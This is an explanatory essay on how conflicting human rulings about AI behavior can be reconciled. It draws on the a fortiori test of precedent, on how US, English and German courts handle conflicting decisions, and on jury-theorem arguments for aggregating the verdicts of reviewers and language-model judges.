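# Reconciling Conflicting Human Rulings on AI Behavior

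## What it means for two human rulings to conflict

Developers shape the behavior of AI systems partly by writing down principles and partly by asking people, called reviewers, to judge what a system did in particular situations. A reviewer might decide whether a chatbot was right to refuse a question, or whether an automated assistant was right to pass on a message. This judgment is a ruling. If the system is meant to use the ruling to help decide similar cases later, the ruling becomes a precedent, as in law. All the decided cases together make up the system's case base. Reviewers often disagree, so a case base of any size is likely to contain rulings that support opposite decisions, and the system will eventually meet a case where it cannot follow all of them.

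Why collect rulings at all, if one can write better principles? Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, answers with a point from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. People who make rules for the future cannot foresee every situation, and they have not yet worked out what they would want in the situations they failed to foresee. A principle such as "be just" leaves a model to fill in the word from whatever its training data made of it. Decided cases fix the word at particular points, and the people who chose the cases have a better idea of what they asked for. (They still cannot fully predict how a model will extrapolate from those cases, as Caputo concedes.)

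In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a procedure for AI. They collected 33 legal questions that people might ask a chatbot, many of them from a Reddit forum. In six workshops, 20 legal experts explained which features of a question changed their minds about the proper answer. A language model then wrote variants of each question by changing those features, and members of the public were to rate how appropriate various kinds of answer would be. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) list such repositories among the methods researchers are pursuing for situations that rules don't settle.

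Some evidence supports the approach. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had members of three Reddit communities judge whether to keep or remove comments, and people from two demographic groups rate how toxic posts were. Participants worked either from written guidelines or from similar past cases, marking each past case as a precedent or as irrelevant. In four of the five groups, using cases instead of guidelines brought decisions closer to the group's own judgments, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points. Language models improved by 20.8 to 32.9 points with the same change. The improvement was statistically significant only when the chosen precedents fully determined the answer, which Chen and Zhang allowed because they treated every recorded judgment as reliable. Courts make a similar assumption under stare decisis, the rule that courts follow precedent, but the assumption is hard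 to maintain once two recorded judgments contradict each other.

### Factors and the a fortiori test

We can't tell whether two rulings conflict until we know which cases each one covers. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, 2026) finds that language models respond quite differently to the facts of a past case and to the decision recorded for it. Theorists of legal reasoning compare the facts of cases by breaking them into factors, which are features that always count toward one particular outcome. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) defines factors this way for lawsuits, where each one favors either the plaintiff or the defendant.

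Factors allow a strict test for when a precedent applies. The new case must be at least as strong for the same outcome, meaning it has every factor that favored that outcome in the precedent and no factor against that outcome that the precedent lacked. This is the a fortiori test, from the Latin for "with stronger reason". Theorists call the account of precedent based on it the result model, because it depends only on the facts and the result, not on the decider's stated reasons.

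In symbols, let F(X) be the factors in case X that favor some act, and A(X) the factors against it. Write ⊆ for "is contained in". A ruling that the act was right in X applies to a new case N when

F(X) ⊆ F(N) and A(N) ⊆ A(X).

For a ruling that the act was wrong, the two sides trade places: A(X) ⊆ A(N) and F(N) ⊆ F(X).

Mullins gives an example of how cautious the test is. A court allows an airline to keep a passenger's pet crocodile off a flight. The crocodile is on a leash or in a cage, which favors the passenger, but it is a safety or hygiene risk, which favors the airline. Another passenger then brings a dog that is also restrained and also a risk, but is an assistance animal. This new fact favors the passenger, so the airline's case is weaker than it was for the crocodile, and the precedent does not apply. A court could still rule for the airline, but the test doesn't require it to.

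### Three rulings and a new message

Suppose a clinic's AI assistant reads patients' messages and must sometimes decide whether to tell the doctor something a patient wrote. Two factors count in favor of telling: the patient's health is at serious risk (H), and the doctor asked to hear about such things (E). Two count against: the patient asked for confidentiality (C), and the patient threatens to leave treatment if the assistant tells (P). Reviewers have ruled on three past cases, and a fourth has just come in.

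| Case | Reviewer | For telling | Against telling | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruling 1, January | A | H | C, P | Telling was right |
| Ruling 2, March | B, senior to A and D | H, E | C | Telling was wrong |
| Ruling 3, February | D, same rank as A | H | C, P | Telling was right |
| New case | none yet | H, E | C, P | ? |

In the new case the patient does not mention how soon the danger is.

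In the January case behind Ruling 1, the only factor for telling was H, and the new case has both H and E. The factors against telling in January were C and P, and the new case has no others. The case for telling is therefore at least as strong as it was in January, so Ruling 1 applies and the assistant should tell the doctor. Ruling 3 has the same factors and verdict, so it applies in the same way.

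Ruling 2 was to keep quiet, so it applies if the case for keeping quiet is at least as strong now as it was in March. In March, C weighed against telling, and H and E weighed in favor. The new case has C, plus P, which also weighs against telling, and it has no factors for telling beyond H and E. Ruling 2 therefore applies as well, and the assistant should say nothing to the doctor.

This is a conflict of rulings because two precedents apply to the same case under the same test and lead to opposite outcomes. The new case can be stronger than its precedents in both directions because each comparison is with a different precedent. It is a stronger case for telling than January's because the doctor asked, and a stronger case for silence than March's because the patient threatens to leave.

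The trouble also predates the new message. Put the four conditions side by side and they form two chains, with the new case N in the middle:

F(Ruling 1) ⊆ F(N) ⊆ F(Ruling 2) and A(Ruling 2) ⊆ A(N) ⊆ A(Ruling 1).

The a fortiori test can also compare the two old cases directly, without N. March's case was at least as strong for telling as January's, since H and E favored telling and only C weighed against it, but reviewer B ruled the other way. Two rulings can conflict over a new case only if they already conflict with each other, and B's ruling conflicted with both earlier ones when B made it. Theorists call a case base consistent when it contains no such pair, and the best-known formal theory of precedent, by the philosopher John Horty, starts by assuming that the base is consistent.

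The four factors allow sixteen combinations, and the two rulings conflict in four of them. January's case contained every factor against telling, so Ruling 1 applies wherever H is present. March's case contained every factor for telling, so Ruling 2 applies wherever C is present. The rulings therefore conflict whenever a patient both reports a serious risk (H) and asks for confidentiality (C). Eight of the other combinations have a clear answer, and the remaining four, with neither H nor C, have no precedent. The four conflicting combinations are probably the ones that matter most for a clinic.

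The same pattern appears in lawsuits. In *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025) construct an example from factors in trade-secret law. In their first case, the plaintiff had taken security measures and wins, even though the product could be reverse-engineered and the plaintiff had told outsiders the secret. In the second, the only factor on the defendant's side is that the product could be reverse-engineered, but the defendant wins, even though the plaintiff had taken security measures and the defendant had obtained the secret by deceit. A third case has all four factors, and both precedents apply to it. Di Florio and colleagues conclude that the facts alone leave the answer uncertain, and they then consider which court decided each case and when.

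### The description makes the conflict

The four factors so far leave out how soon the danger would come. Suppose it was days away in January and February but years away in March. We can then add a factor, U, which favors telling when the danger is near. Rulings 1 and 3 now have both H and U in favor of telling. March's case lacks U, so it is no longer as strong for telling as theirs, and the rulings no longer conflict. But the assistant doesn't know which rulings apply to the new patient, who didn't say how near the danger is. If it is near, only Rulings 1 and 3 apply, and if it is distant, only Ruling 2 does.

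If E and P are instead irrelevant, all three rulings depend only on H and C, and the reviewers gave opposite verdicts on the same relevant facts. The patients are the same in each version.

Schauer argues in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* that any two legal cases share some properties and differ in others, so the maxim that like cases should be treated alike is empty until someone supplies a standard of likeness. He holds that judges ascribe likeness to cases rather than find it, and that following precedent means deliberately ignoring differences, even relevant ones, for the sake of stability and coherence.

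The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* illustrates how much the wording of a precedent matters with a famous case about a decomposing snail in an opaque bottle of ginger beer. The court held the manufacturer liable to the person who fell ill. The ginger beer was a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, and a thing that can injure people if made carelessly, and the precedent could be worded in terms of any of these. Each wider description extends the precedent to more later cases, so it has more opportunities to conflict with another precedent.

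Two cases always differ in some way, but a difference can resolve a conflict between their rulings only if it is a factor. If January's patient wrote on a Tuesday, for example, that is not a factor, because it counts neither for telling nor against it. It is harder to rule out a plausible difference that somebody notices only after seeing which way the precedents go. Schauer recalls that the American scholars known as the Legal Realists thought judges routinely reasoned backward in this way: with enough precedents, a judge could find one to justify an outcome he or she already preferred. On the result model, as Mullins explains, only the facts that the earlier court treated as material count. A court's stated reasons help later courts identify those facts, but a reviewer's record of just "right" or "wrong" does not.

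Somebody therefore has to list the factors, preferably before conflicts appear. The experts whom Feng and colleagues consulted did something similar for a question from the owner of a mobile-game company. They wanted to know where the company operated, whether minors played, and what sort of data it collected. (These are dimensions more than factors, since "whether minors played" favors no answer until one knows whether they did.) Caputo objects that a list from experts excludes features that other people would have weighed. That is a real drawback, but without a fixed list the test gives no stable answer about whether two rulings conflict, so it seems better to fix one and revise it openly.

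### Where conflicts come from

In *A Bayesian View of the Result Model*, Morello and Ciabattoni imagine a robot that learns how to act from questionnaires. Each user describes what should happen in some situation, and the answers serve as precedents. The paper names three ways such a set of precedents can come to contradict itself.

The factors may be too coarse. Morello and Ciabattoni found this in a set of US court decisions on whether police had enough suspicion to prolong a traffic stop and look for drugs. The factor "Vehicle contents suggest drugs" favors the government, which won some cases with that factor alone and lost others with that factor and several more on its side. According to the text of the decisions, the factor stood for something like a strong smell of marijuana or white powder visible on the driver in the cases the government won, and for a faint odor or some syringes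 in the cases it lost. Splitting the factor into a strong and a weak version would probably remove the contradiction. Morello and Ciabattoni add that many of the inconsistencies may stem from differences in how jurisdictions categorize cases, which is again a fault in the description. In the clinic, H may also be too coarse if it covers both an overdose tonight and a habit that will damage the patient's liver in twenty years.

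The reviewers may instead hold different values. A and D may put a patient's safety above almost everything, while B thinks that patients who cannot trust the assistant will stop writing to it, and that this does more harm in the end. All three could read the same messages, agree on every fact, and still rule as they did. A more detailed list of factors would not help, because there are no further facts to add.

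Or the case may be so borderline that one person would decide it differently on different days. B might have ruled that telling was right if B had read the March message a week later, even without learning anything new or changing any principle. Feng and colleagues warned that cases roughly like this, which are ambiguous or on which people take no firm stance, may make weak precedents.

The three causes of conflict call for different repairs, and how often each occurs among reviewers of AI behavior is an empirical question. The entries in the clinic's case base can't answer it, because Ruling 2 would have the same letters and verdict whether B was looking at a remote danger, cared more about confidence, or could have gone either way.

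## How courts handle conflicting precedents: hierarchy, circuit splits and en banc review

Like the clinic's assistant, a judge who finds two conflicting decisions often can't tell why the people who made them disagreed. Courts have rules that let the judge decide the case anyway. Most of these rules depend on which court made each decision and when, which the judge can look up. The US federal courts are a useful example because they publish detailed statistics and leave many conflicts unresolved.

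### Three tiers of courts

Most federal cases begin in a district court, which holds trials. Every state has at least one. The losing party can appeal to a court of appeals. Twelve of the thirteen courts of appeals cover regions called circuits (the Sixth Circuit, for example, covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee), and the thirteenth hears appeals on certain subjects, such as patents, from the whole country. The courts of appeals must accept every proper appeal, and a panel of three judges from a larger bench normally decides it. The Supreme Court sits above them, and its nine justices choose nearly all of their own cases.

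Stare decisis applies both vertically and horizontally in this hierarchy. Vertical stare decisis means that a lower court follows the courts above it, even when its judges think the higher court got the law wrong. In the 1990s a court of appeals applied an old Supreme Court antitrust precedent even though it described the precedent's foundations as "wobbly" and "moth-eaten". The Supreme Court agreed about the foundations and overruled the precedent, but held that the lower court had been right to follow it, since only the Supreme Court may overrule its own decisions. It had given similar guidance in 1989 for cases where two lines of its decisions conflict. The lower court should follow the decision that directly controls the case, even if the reasoning of the other line has undermined it, and leave the overruling to the justices.

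Horizontal stare decisis, the practice of a court following its own earlier decisions, varies by tier. The Supreme Court can overrule its earlier decisions, though it usually looks for a special reason. A district judge's decision does not bind other district judges. The courts of appeals are the strictest. *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, describes a doctrine that all thirteen share, called the law of the circuit. The first panel to publish a decision on a legal question generally settles it for every later panel of that court. Only the Supreme Court, Congress, or a later decision of the same court, usually by its full bench, can change the answer. Without this doctrine, the law in Ohio would depend on which three judges heard a case.

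A federal appeals court's precedents bind only courts within its own circuit. A Sixth Circuit panel may find a Third Circuit decision persuasive, but it doesn't have to follow it.

### When two panels of one circuit conflict

Panels of the same court sometimes issue conflicting decisions, even though the law of the circuit should prevent this. Conflicts can happen because a panel overlooks an earlier decision or reads it more narrowly than later judges think possible.

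The judge who has to apply both decisions will first try to read them as consistent. If that fails, most circuits tell the judge to follow the earlier one. The full bench of the Fourth Circuit explained in 2004 that the second panel had no power to depart from the first, so its decision was a mistake from the day it came out. Eighth Circuit panels used to follow whichever line of decisions they found more convincing, until their full bench adopted the earliest-decision rule in 2011. Since 1987, a Ninth Circuit panel that meets a conflict it cannot reconcile has instead had to ask for a larger bench to resolve it.

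The earliest-decision rule applies regardless of which decision is better. If the clinic's reviewers worked like panels of one circuit, B would have had to follow A's January ruling even if B disagreed with it. B's seniority would have made no difference, because no panel outranks another. Since B ruled the other way, a later judge would disregard B's ruling and tell the doctor.

The earliest-decision rule is harder to apply when judges disagree about whether a conflict exists. In 2025 a Fourth Circuit panel adopted a stricter test for granting a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a lawsuit is pending. That October Judge King wrote that the new test contradicted binding decisions of both the Supreme Court and the Fourth Circuit, so lower courts were free to ignore it, and noted that some of them were confused. King was writing only for himself, in a short opinion on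 a request for more time. The panel's majority presumably thought its test fitted the precedents. A district judge in Maryland could therefore know the earliest-decision rule and still not know which test to use.

### A circuit split, from 1981 to 2025

A conflict between circuits lasts longer because neither court broke a rule by disagreeing. A circuit split occurs when two or more courts of appeals answer the same question of federal law differently. One such split was slow to end, lasting until 2025.

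US law forbids employers to discriminate because of race, sex and some other traits. Someone who sues without direct proof of discrimination usually has to start by showing circumstances that make discrimination a plausible explanation, which is a light burden. In 1981 the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit held, in a case brought by a white railroad worker, that a plaintiff from a majority group must also show "background circumstances" suggesting that the employer is one of the unusual ones that discriminate against the majority. The Sixth, Seventh, Eighth and Tenth Circuits later adopted the same requirement. The Third Circuit rejected it in 1999, and the Eleventh Circuit did so in 2011.

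From then on, a plaintiff could get a hearing in Pittsburgh and be denied one in Ohio on the same facts. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, worked for Ohio's Department of Youth Services. In 2019 the department turned her down for a management job and gave it to a lesbian woman, then demoted her and gave her old job to a gay man. Ames sued. The Sixth Circuit ruled for the department in 2023 because she had not shown background circumstances, such as a gay decision-maker or statistics that revealed a pattern. Judge Raymond Kethledge concurred because the law of the circuit required him to apply its precedent, but he wrote separately that the precedent was wrong.

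The Supreme Court agreed in October 2024 to hear Ames's appeal. In June 2025, twenty-six years after the Third Circuit's decision, it held unanimously that the statute protects every individual in the same way, so courts may not ask more of plaintiffs from majority groups. It sent the case back for the lower courts to reconsider. The five circuits that had used the extra requirement dropped it at once.

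Before the Supreme Court ruled, counting circuits would have given no clear answer. Five had adopted the requirement and two had expressly rejected it, while the others had mostly handled such cases without it. The Supreme Court ultimately disagreed with the five.

### How the Supreme Court chooses its conflicts

Ames's request was a petition for certiorari, the filing used to ask the Supreme Court to review a lower court's decision. At least four of the nine justices must vote to grant it. If the Court denies it, the lower court's decision stands, but the denial sets no precedent on the legal question.

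The Court had no such choice for most of its history. According to *Which Splits?*, an article in the *California Law Review*, until 1891 it had to review every case within its appellate jurisdiction. In 1890 its docket held more than 1,800 cases, and the justices thought they could handle about a quarter of that. Congress created the courts of appeals in 1891 to take over most of the work, and in 1925 it made most Supreme Court review optional. Some justices have understood the 1925 change to include a promise to keep federal law uniform. Circuit splits in the modern sense are a by-product of these reforms, which gave final say in most cases to several courts of equal rank.

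Under Rule 10 of the Supreme Court's rules, the justices grant a petition for review only for "compelling reasons". These include conflicts between two courts of appeals "on the same important matter", between a court of appeals and a state's highest court, between two states' highest courts, or between a lower court's decision and the Supreme Court's own. The justices may also take an important question that they have never settled, or step in when a lower court has departed badly from ordinary procedure. A split alone is not enough, since the matter must also be important.

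The justices have sometimes taken splits on quite small matters. Frost (2008), in *Overvaluing Uniformity*, notes that they have ruled on whether a party can serve a complaint by fax and whether a signature on a notice of appeal may be typed. Frost thinks they spend too much effort on uniformity and says 70 percent of their docket concerns splits. The Congressional Research Service reports that commentators often find around 70 percent, counting apparent conflicts, while *Which Splits?* puts the share at about half. The figures probably differ because lawyers who want review have good reason to describe a disagreement as a split, and researchers have to decide how many of those claims to accept. Even at the lower figure, conflict is the largest single reason for review.

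The Court still hears very few of them. In the term that began in October 2024, it received 3,856 cases and decided 68 after argument. The twelve regional courts of appeals decided 24,318 appeals on the merits in the year to September 2025 and published 3,420 precedential opinions, about fifty for each argued case the Supreme Court decided. For the Court's next term, Ballotpedia's *Robe & Gavel* (2026) counts 59 cases accepted for argument, one of which the justices then dismissed.

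The best data on what happens to the rest comes from *Legal Uniformity in American Courts* (Beim and Rader, 2019), which traced splits that arose between 2005 and 2013 and identified every circuit and case involved in each. The Supreme Court had resolved 43 of the 136 splits, about a third, all within three years of their beginning. It was more likely to act when courts were disagreeing at the same time and more of them were joining the split. After three years, the chance of resolution did not rise as a split got older. The unresolved splits persisted, and people kept suing over the same questions.

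The split in Ames's case was far older than three years, and *Which Splits?* mentions another that the Court took up after 28 years. Splits that began in 2005 or later could not have lasted that long by 2019, so Beim and Rader may have missed some late resolutions. But it is hard to dismiss their main result that most splits outlast the period in which the Supreme Court is likely to notice them.

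The Congressional Research Service lists 97 decisions from 2025 in which a court of appeals acknowledged a split that was still open in July 2026, and 28 of them concern criminal law. The true number is higher because the list covers only subjects of interest to Congress. The February edition of the same report, *The U.S. Courts of Appeals* (2026), listed 106. The list leaves out decisions that a higher bench has since set aside, which would explain the drop.

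Congress can also end a split by rewriting the statute, but it seldom does so in response to the courts of appeals, partly because few people hear about their rulings. The Congressional Research Service cites one study that found 65 laws between 1990 and 1998 that overrode or confirmed a decision of those courts. Another study found 104 overrides of the Supreme Court over roughly the same years, although that Court decides a tiny fraction as many cases.

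### En banc review

A court of appeals can settle some conflicts itself, by rehearing a case before its full bench. This is en banc review. The Supreme Court (2024) adopted the current rule on it, Rule 40 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which took effect that December. A party who wants a rehearing must begin by stating one of four grounds:

- The panel's decision conflicts with another decision of the same court.
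- It conflicts with a decision of the Supreme Court.
- It conflicts with a decision of another court of appeals.
- The case raises a question of exceptional importance.

A party that seeks en banc rehearing because of a conflicting decision must cite that decision. A majority of the court's active judges must then vote for rehearing, which is "not favored" under the rule. Conflict with another circuit used to be listed only as an example of a question of exceptional importance, but it is now a separate ground for rehearing. A court that is alone on one side of a circuit split can therefore use en banc rehearing to change its position without waiting for the Supreme Court.

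Federal appeals courts very rarely decide cases en banc. U.S. Courts' *Table B-10* records 42 en banc decisions among 24,318 merits decisions in the year to September 2025, or about one in 580. The Ninth Circuit accounted for 14 and the Fifth for eight, while the First and District of Columbia Circuits had none.

The Ninth Circuit reports that in fiscal year 2025, parties filed 730 petitions for en banc review, and its judges voted on 30 and granted 11. The court has 29 judgeships, too many to sit together easily, so it hears en banc cases with eleven judges: the chief judge and ten others drawn by lot. Six judges can therefore set precedent that binds the whole circuit, including judges who disagree.

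Rehearing also takes time. The Ninth Circuit's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* lists *Rhode v. Bonta*, a challenge to California's background checks for people buying ammunition. The panel ruled in July 2025, the court voted in December to rehear the case, and the en banc court heard argument in March 2026. Once the court votes to rehear a case, the panel's opinion no longer counts as precedent, so the question is open again for months.

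### The dispute in the Fourth Circuit

Judges disagree about how often a full court should rehear a panel's decision, as the Fourth Circuit's *National Association of Immigration Judges v. Owen* (2025) showed. Immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department, had challenged a policy requiring them to get approval before speaking publicly in their official role. A unanimous panel sent the case back to the district court to find out whether the system for handling federal employees' complaints still worked as Congress intended. In November 2025 the full court voted nine to six against rehearing the case.

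Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson voted against rehearing a case en banc despite thinking the panel was wrong. Wilkinson called a bench of fifteen "a bit of an ungainly beast", whose members compete for time and often end up with splintered opinions, and saw little reason to expect a better answer from it than from three judges. In Wilkinson's view, each rehearing also makes other parties wait longer for their first hearing and delays Supreme Court review. Wilkinson considered the "exceptional importance" standard subjective, since any judge can find a case that seems to meet it, and complained that the court had held five votes on rehearing in three months.

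Judge Stephanie Thacker, who agreed with the panel, replied that the rules provide for en banc review and that the Fourth Circuit was hardly overusing it. The court had held 17 en banc proceedings from 2021 to 2025, compared with 55 from 1995 to 1999, and it disposes of about 3,500 cases a year. Thacker also raised the possibility that most of the court might think a panel had got an important question wrong. If the judges left the question to the Supreme Court, and the Supreme Court never took the case, the minority's view would remain the law of the circuit.

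Thacker and Wilkinson disagreed partly because Thacker counted hearings, while Wilkinson was worried about votes, which take up judges' time even when they fail. *General Order 2024-06* (2024) gives the same reason for discouraging requests in the Fifth Circuit, where every active judge has to study each one. The Supreme Court's numbers strongly support Thacker on the hypothetical, because they make it hard to rely on the justices to correct a panel. Wilkinson's argument about importance is stronger, because that test has no natural limit.

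Their disagreement doesn't really extend to conflicting precedents. Wilkinson accepted that en banc review has some value in "ironing out intra-circuit conflicts". Judge Marvin Quattlebaum, one of the six judges who lost the vote, wrote a dissent that three others joined. He relied on conflict as well as importance, arguing that the Supreme Court had twice answered the question that the panel treated as open. So here too the judges disagreed about whether there was a conflict at all.

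Some courts consult the full bench without holding a second hearing. The Tenth Circuit generally circulates a panel's opinion to all its judges for comment before publishing it. The District of Columbia Circuit uses the Irons procedure, in which a panel that wants to depart from an earlier decision sends its draft to the whole court. If the other judges agree, the panel adds a footnote stating that the full court has endorsed the change. *Iron-ing out Circuit Splits* proposes also using the procedure to prevent and resolve splits between circuits.

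### England and Germany

The English Court of Appeal also sits mostly in panels of three, and it settled how far those panels bind one another in *Young v Bristol Aeroplane* (1944). A worker injured by a machine had accepted statutory compensation and then sued the employer for damages, which earlier Court of Appeal decisions barred. Six judges held that the court must follow its own decisions, with three exceptions. If two of its decisions conflict, it chooses which to follow. It must refuse to follow a decision that is inconsistent with one of the House of Lords, then the highest court. And it need not follow a decision made per incuriam, meaning in ignorance of a statute or precedent that should have controlled the result.

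The judges added that a larger bench has no more power than a panel of three. The Court of Appeal therefore could not overrule a panel's decision by convening more judges, as American appeals courts can, and a party who thought a consistent line of its decisions was wrong had to appeal to the House of Lords.

An English High Court judge faced with two inconsistent High Court decisions should normally follow the later one, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in 2016. The usual reason is that the later judge has considered the earlier decision and explained why it was wrong. American appeals courts prefer the earlier decision because the second panel had no authority to disagree with it, but High Court judges do have that authority, so that reason does not apply to them.

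Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, tries to prevent conflicts between its specialized panels, called senates. Past decisions do not formally bind a senate as they would an American panel, but a senate that wants to depart from another's decision must first ask whether the other still holds to it. If it does, the question goes to a Grand Senate, an enlarged bench with members from all the civil or all the criminal senates. When a civil senate disagrees with a criminal one, the two Grand Senates sit together.

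In 2014, for example, the Second Criminal Senate wanted to end the old practice of convicting a defendant of "theft or receiving stolen goods" when the evidence proved that one of the two had happened but not which. It asked the other criminal senates, which did not agree, and in 2017 the Grand Senate upheld the practice. German lawyers joke about *horror pleni*, a fear of the full bench, which leads senates to avoid the duty to refer a question by finding some difference between two cases instead of admitting that they disagree.

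If the clinic's three reviewers had equal rank, as supposed earlier, the legal systems above would handle the new message in quite different ways.

| Court whose rule the clinic borrows | Treatment of the conflict | The new message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth or Eighth Circuit | The earliest decision governs | Tell the doctor |
| Ninth Circuit | A larger bench must decide | No answer until it does |
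| English Court of Appeal | The later court chooses | Either |
| English High Court | The later decision normally governs | Say nothing |
| German Federal Court of Justice | B must ask A and D before ruling in March | Depends on what they settled in March |

### What a body of AI reviewers usually lacks

These rules work because of the institutions around them, and people who rule on the behavior of AI systems seldom have those institutions.

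Courts have fixed jurisdictions, so a circuit split rarely leaves a judge unsure which rule to apply, though it is unfair to people in the circuit with the less favorable rule. During the split over background circumstances, a district judge in Ohio always knew that the Third Circuit's decision had no force there. The clinic's assistant has no such divisions. A, B and D ruled for the same assistant and the same patients, so their disagreement is more like a conflict within one circuit. A developer could create jurisdictions by letting each clinic's reviewers rule only for that clinic, much as each Reddit community in Chen and Zhang's study judged comments by its own standards. Jurisdictions are harder to draw for a general chatbot that answers everyone, and a developer who drew them would have to accept that users in the same situation get different treatment.

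Reviewers usually have no top court either, and B's seniority doesn't make B one. The Supreme Court can overrule the courts below because everyone accepted its authority to do so before any dispute arose, and its decisions replace theirs. B's March ruling went into the case base beside the other two, and nobody had said that it replaced them. The developer could act as the top court by writing a principle that settles the matter, much as Congress can amend a statute. But if the Supreme Court resolves only about a third of circuit splits, a small team is unlikely to keep up with a case base that gains new rulings every day.

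Timing may also matter, because the earliest-decision rule assumes that the second panel could have read the first panel's opinion. Reviewers who work in parallel may never see one another's rulings, in which case the order in which they finish is mostly chance. If B did not know of A's January ruling, an English lawyer might call B's March ruling per incuriam (made in ignorance of binding authority), but only if A's ruling was binding on B, and nobody had told B that it was.

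The biggest difference is probably that courts have parties who appeal. In 2025, people who had lost their cases filed the petitions alleging conflicts in the Ninth Circuit's decisions, so the court did not have to search for them itself. These parties had 14 days to file, or 45 in most civil cases involving the government, and a strong reason to search carefully. A patient may not know that a ruling affected whether their message reached the doctor, and the reviewers gain nothing by finding out that they contradicted a colleague.

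Software could do some of the searching instead. If someone has recorded the factors, it could run the a fortiori test on every new ruling the day it comes in. It would have flagged B's ruling in March. Without such a check, the conflict would go unnoticed until a patient like the fourth one wrote in.

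## Combine the verdicts: averaging, voting and weighting

Two of the three rulings that apply to the clinic's new message favor telling the doctor, and one favors silence. The assistant could follow the majority. Courts don't usually count precedents this way, but judges on a panel do vote, and a two-to-one split still decides the case. Counting works even when no reviewer outranks another and nobody recorded the dates. It is also supported by a mathematical argument from 1785.

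### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, imagined a group choosing between two verdicts, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability p, greater than one half, of picking the correct one. The members are also independent, so whether one is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Condorcet showed that under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

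In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann compare the members to tosses of a coin that slightly favors the truth. The more tosses there are, the more likely it is that most of them come up "correct". For a group of n members, the probability that exactly k are right is

C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n. Adding up these terms for every k above n/2 gives the probability that the majority is right.

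If 11 reviewers are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right about 75 percent of the time. That figure is the sum of the chances that exactly six are right (22.1 percent), exactly seven (23.6 percent), and so on up to all eleven (0.4 percent). With three reviewers, as in the clinic, it is about 65 percent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, the majority passes 80 percent with 17 such voters. Passing 80 percent takes 71 voters if each is right 55 percent of the time, and 1,771 if each is right 51 percent of the time. A developer who can't find excellent reviewers can therefore get accurate rulings from many mediocre ones, without knowing which of them are better.

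By the same arithmetic, voting makes the verdict less reliable when reviewers are usually wrong. If the 11 reviewers are each right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 25 percent of the time, and adding reviewers lowers that figure further. Dietrich and Spiekermann think that people are probably right more often than not overall, but wrong more often than not on some kinds of question, such as those with misleading evidence. In the clinic, a patient might describe a dangerous drug interaction as a mild stomach upset. Most reviewers without medical training would wrongly rule that the assistant should keep quiet, and a majority vote of a hundred such reviewers would be more likely to make that mistake than a majority vote of three.

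The theorem also assumes that a correct verdict exists before anyone votes. A standard the developer has already adopted can supply that verdict, and reviewers can then be right or wrong about how it applies. If reviewers disagree about the standard itself, there may be no correct verdict.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Independence is hard to achieve even when reviewers never talk to each other. Their errors can still have a common cause, such as the same incomplete evidence, the same training or the same noisy office.

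Suppose the 11 reviewers all read the same summary of each message instead of the message itself. Three quarters of the summaries are good, and reviewers who read them rule correctly 70 percent of the time. The rest are misleading, and reviewers who read them rule correctly only 30 percent of the time. Each reviewer is still right 60 percent of the time overall. But the majority is right 92 percent of the time after a good summary and 8 percent after a misleading one, or 71 percent of the time overall.

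That is only slightly below 75 percent, so adding reviewers would improve it little. A thousand reviewers would nearly always be right after a good summary and nearly always wrong after a misleading one, so their majority would be right about 75 percent of the time, however many more the developer hired. Dietrich and Spiekermann proved more generally that as a group grows, the accuracy of its majority approaches the probability that the shared circumstances point toward the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way.

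Statisticians measure the loss with an effective number of votes. If ρ is the average correlation between two reviewers' errors (0 if they err independently, 1 if they always err together), then n reviewers carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the example with summaries, ρ is 0.125, so the 11 reviewers are worth about five. No number of reviewers would be worth more than 1/ρ, or eight.

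*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair of sentences, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. The majority of nine independent models would have been right about 94 percent of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, while independent models would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time.

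*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten openly available models. Even when all ten agreed, they provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. So a developer who replaces three human reviewers with ten models may gain little or nothing.

Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the models' labels. However, the test took a human majority's verdict as the correct answer, so the estimate leaves out mistakes that most people share.

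The effective number is also only a rough guide. As *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) recounts, the economist Serguei Kaniovski showed that groups with identical correlations between pairs of voters can have majorities of very different accuracy. Negative correlation can help, because groups that tend to err in opposite directions correct each other. A clinic might therefore get better verdicts from one nurse and one privacy lawyer than from two nurses, even if the second nurse is a better reviewer than the lawyer.

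A plain count also ignores differences in reviewers' skill. If reviewers' errors are independent and the developer knows how often each reviewer is right, the best weight for a reviewer who is right with probability p is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41, so one 90 percent reviewer outweighs five 60 percent reviewers but not six.

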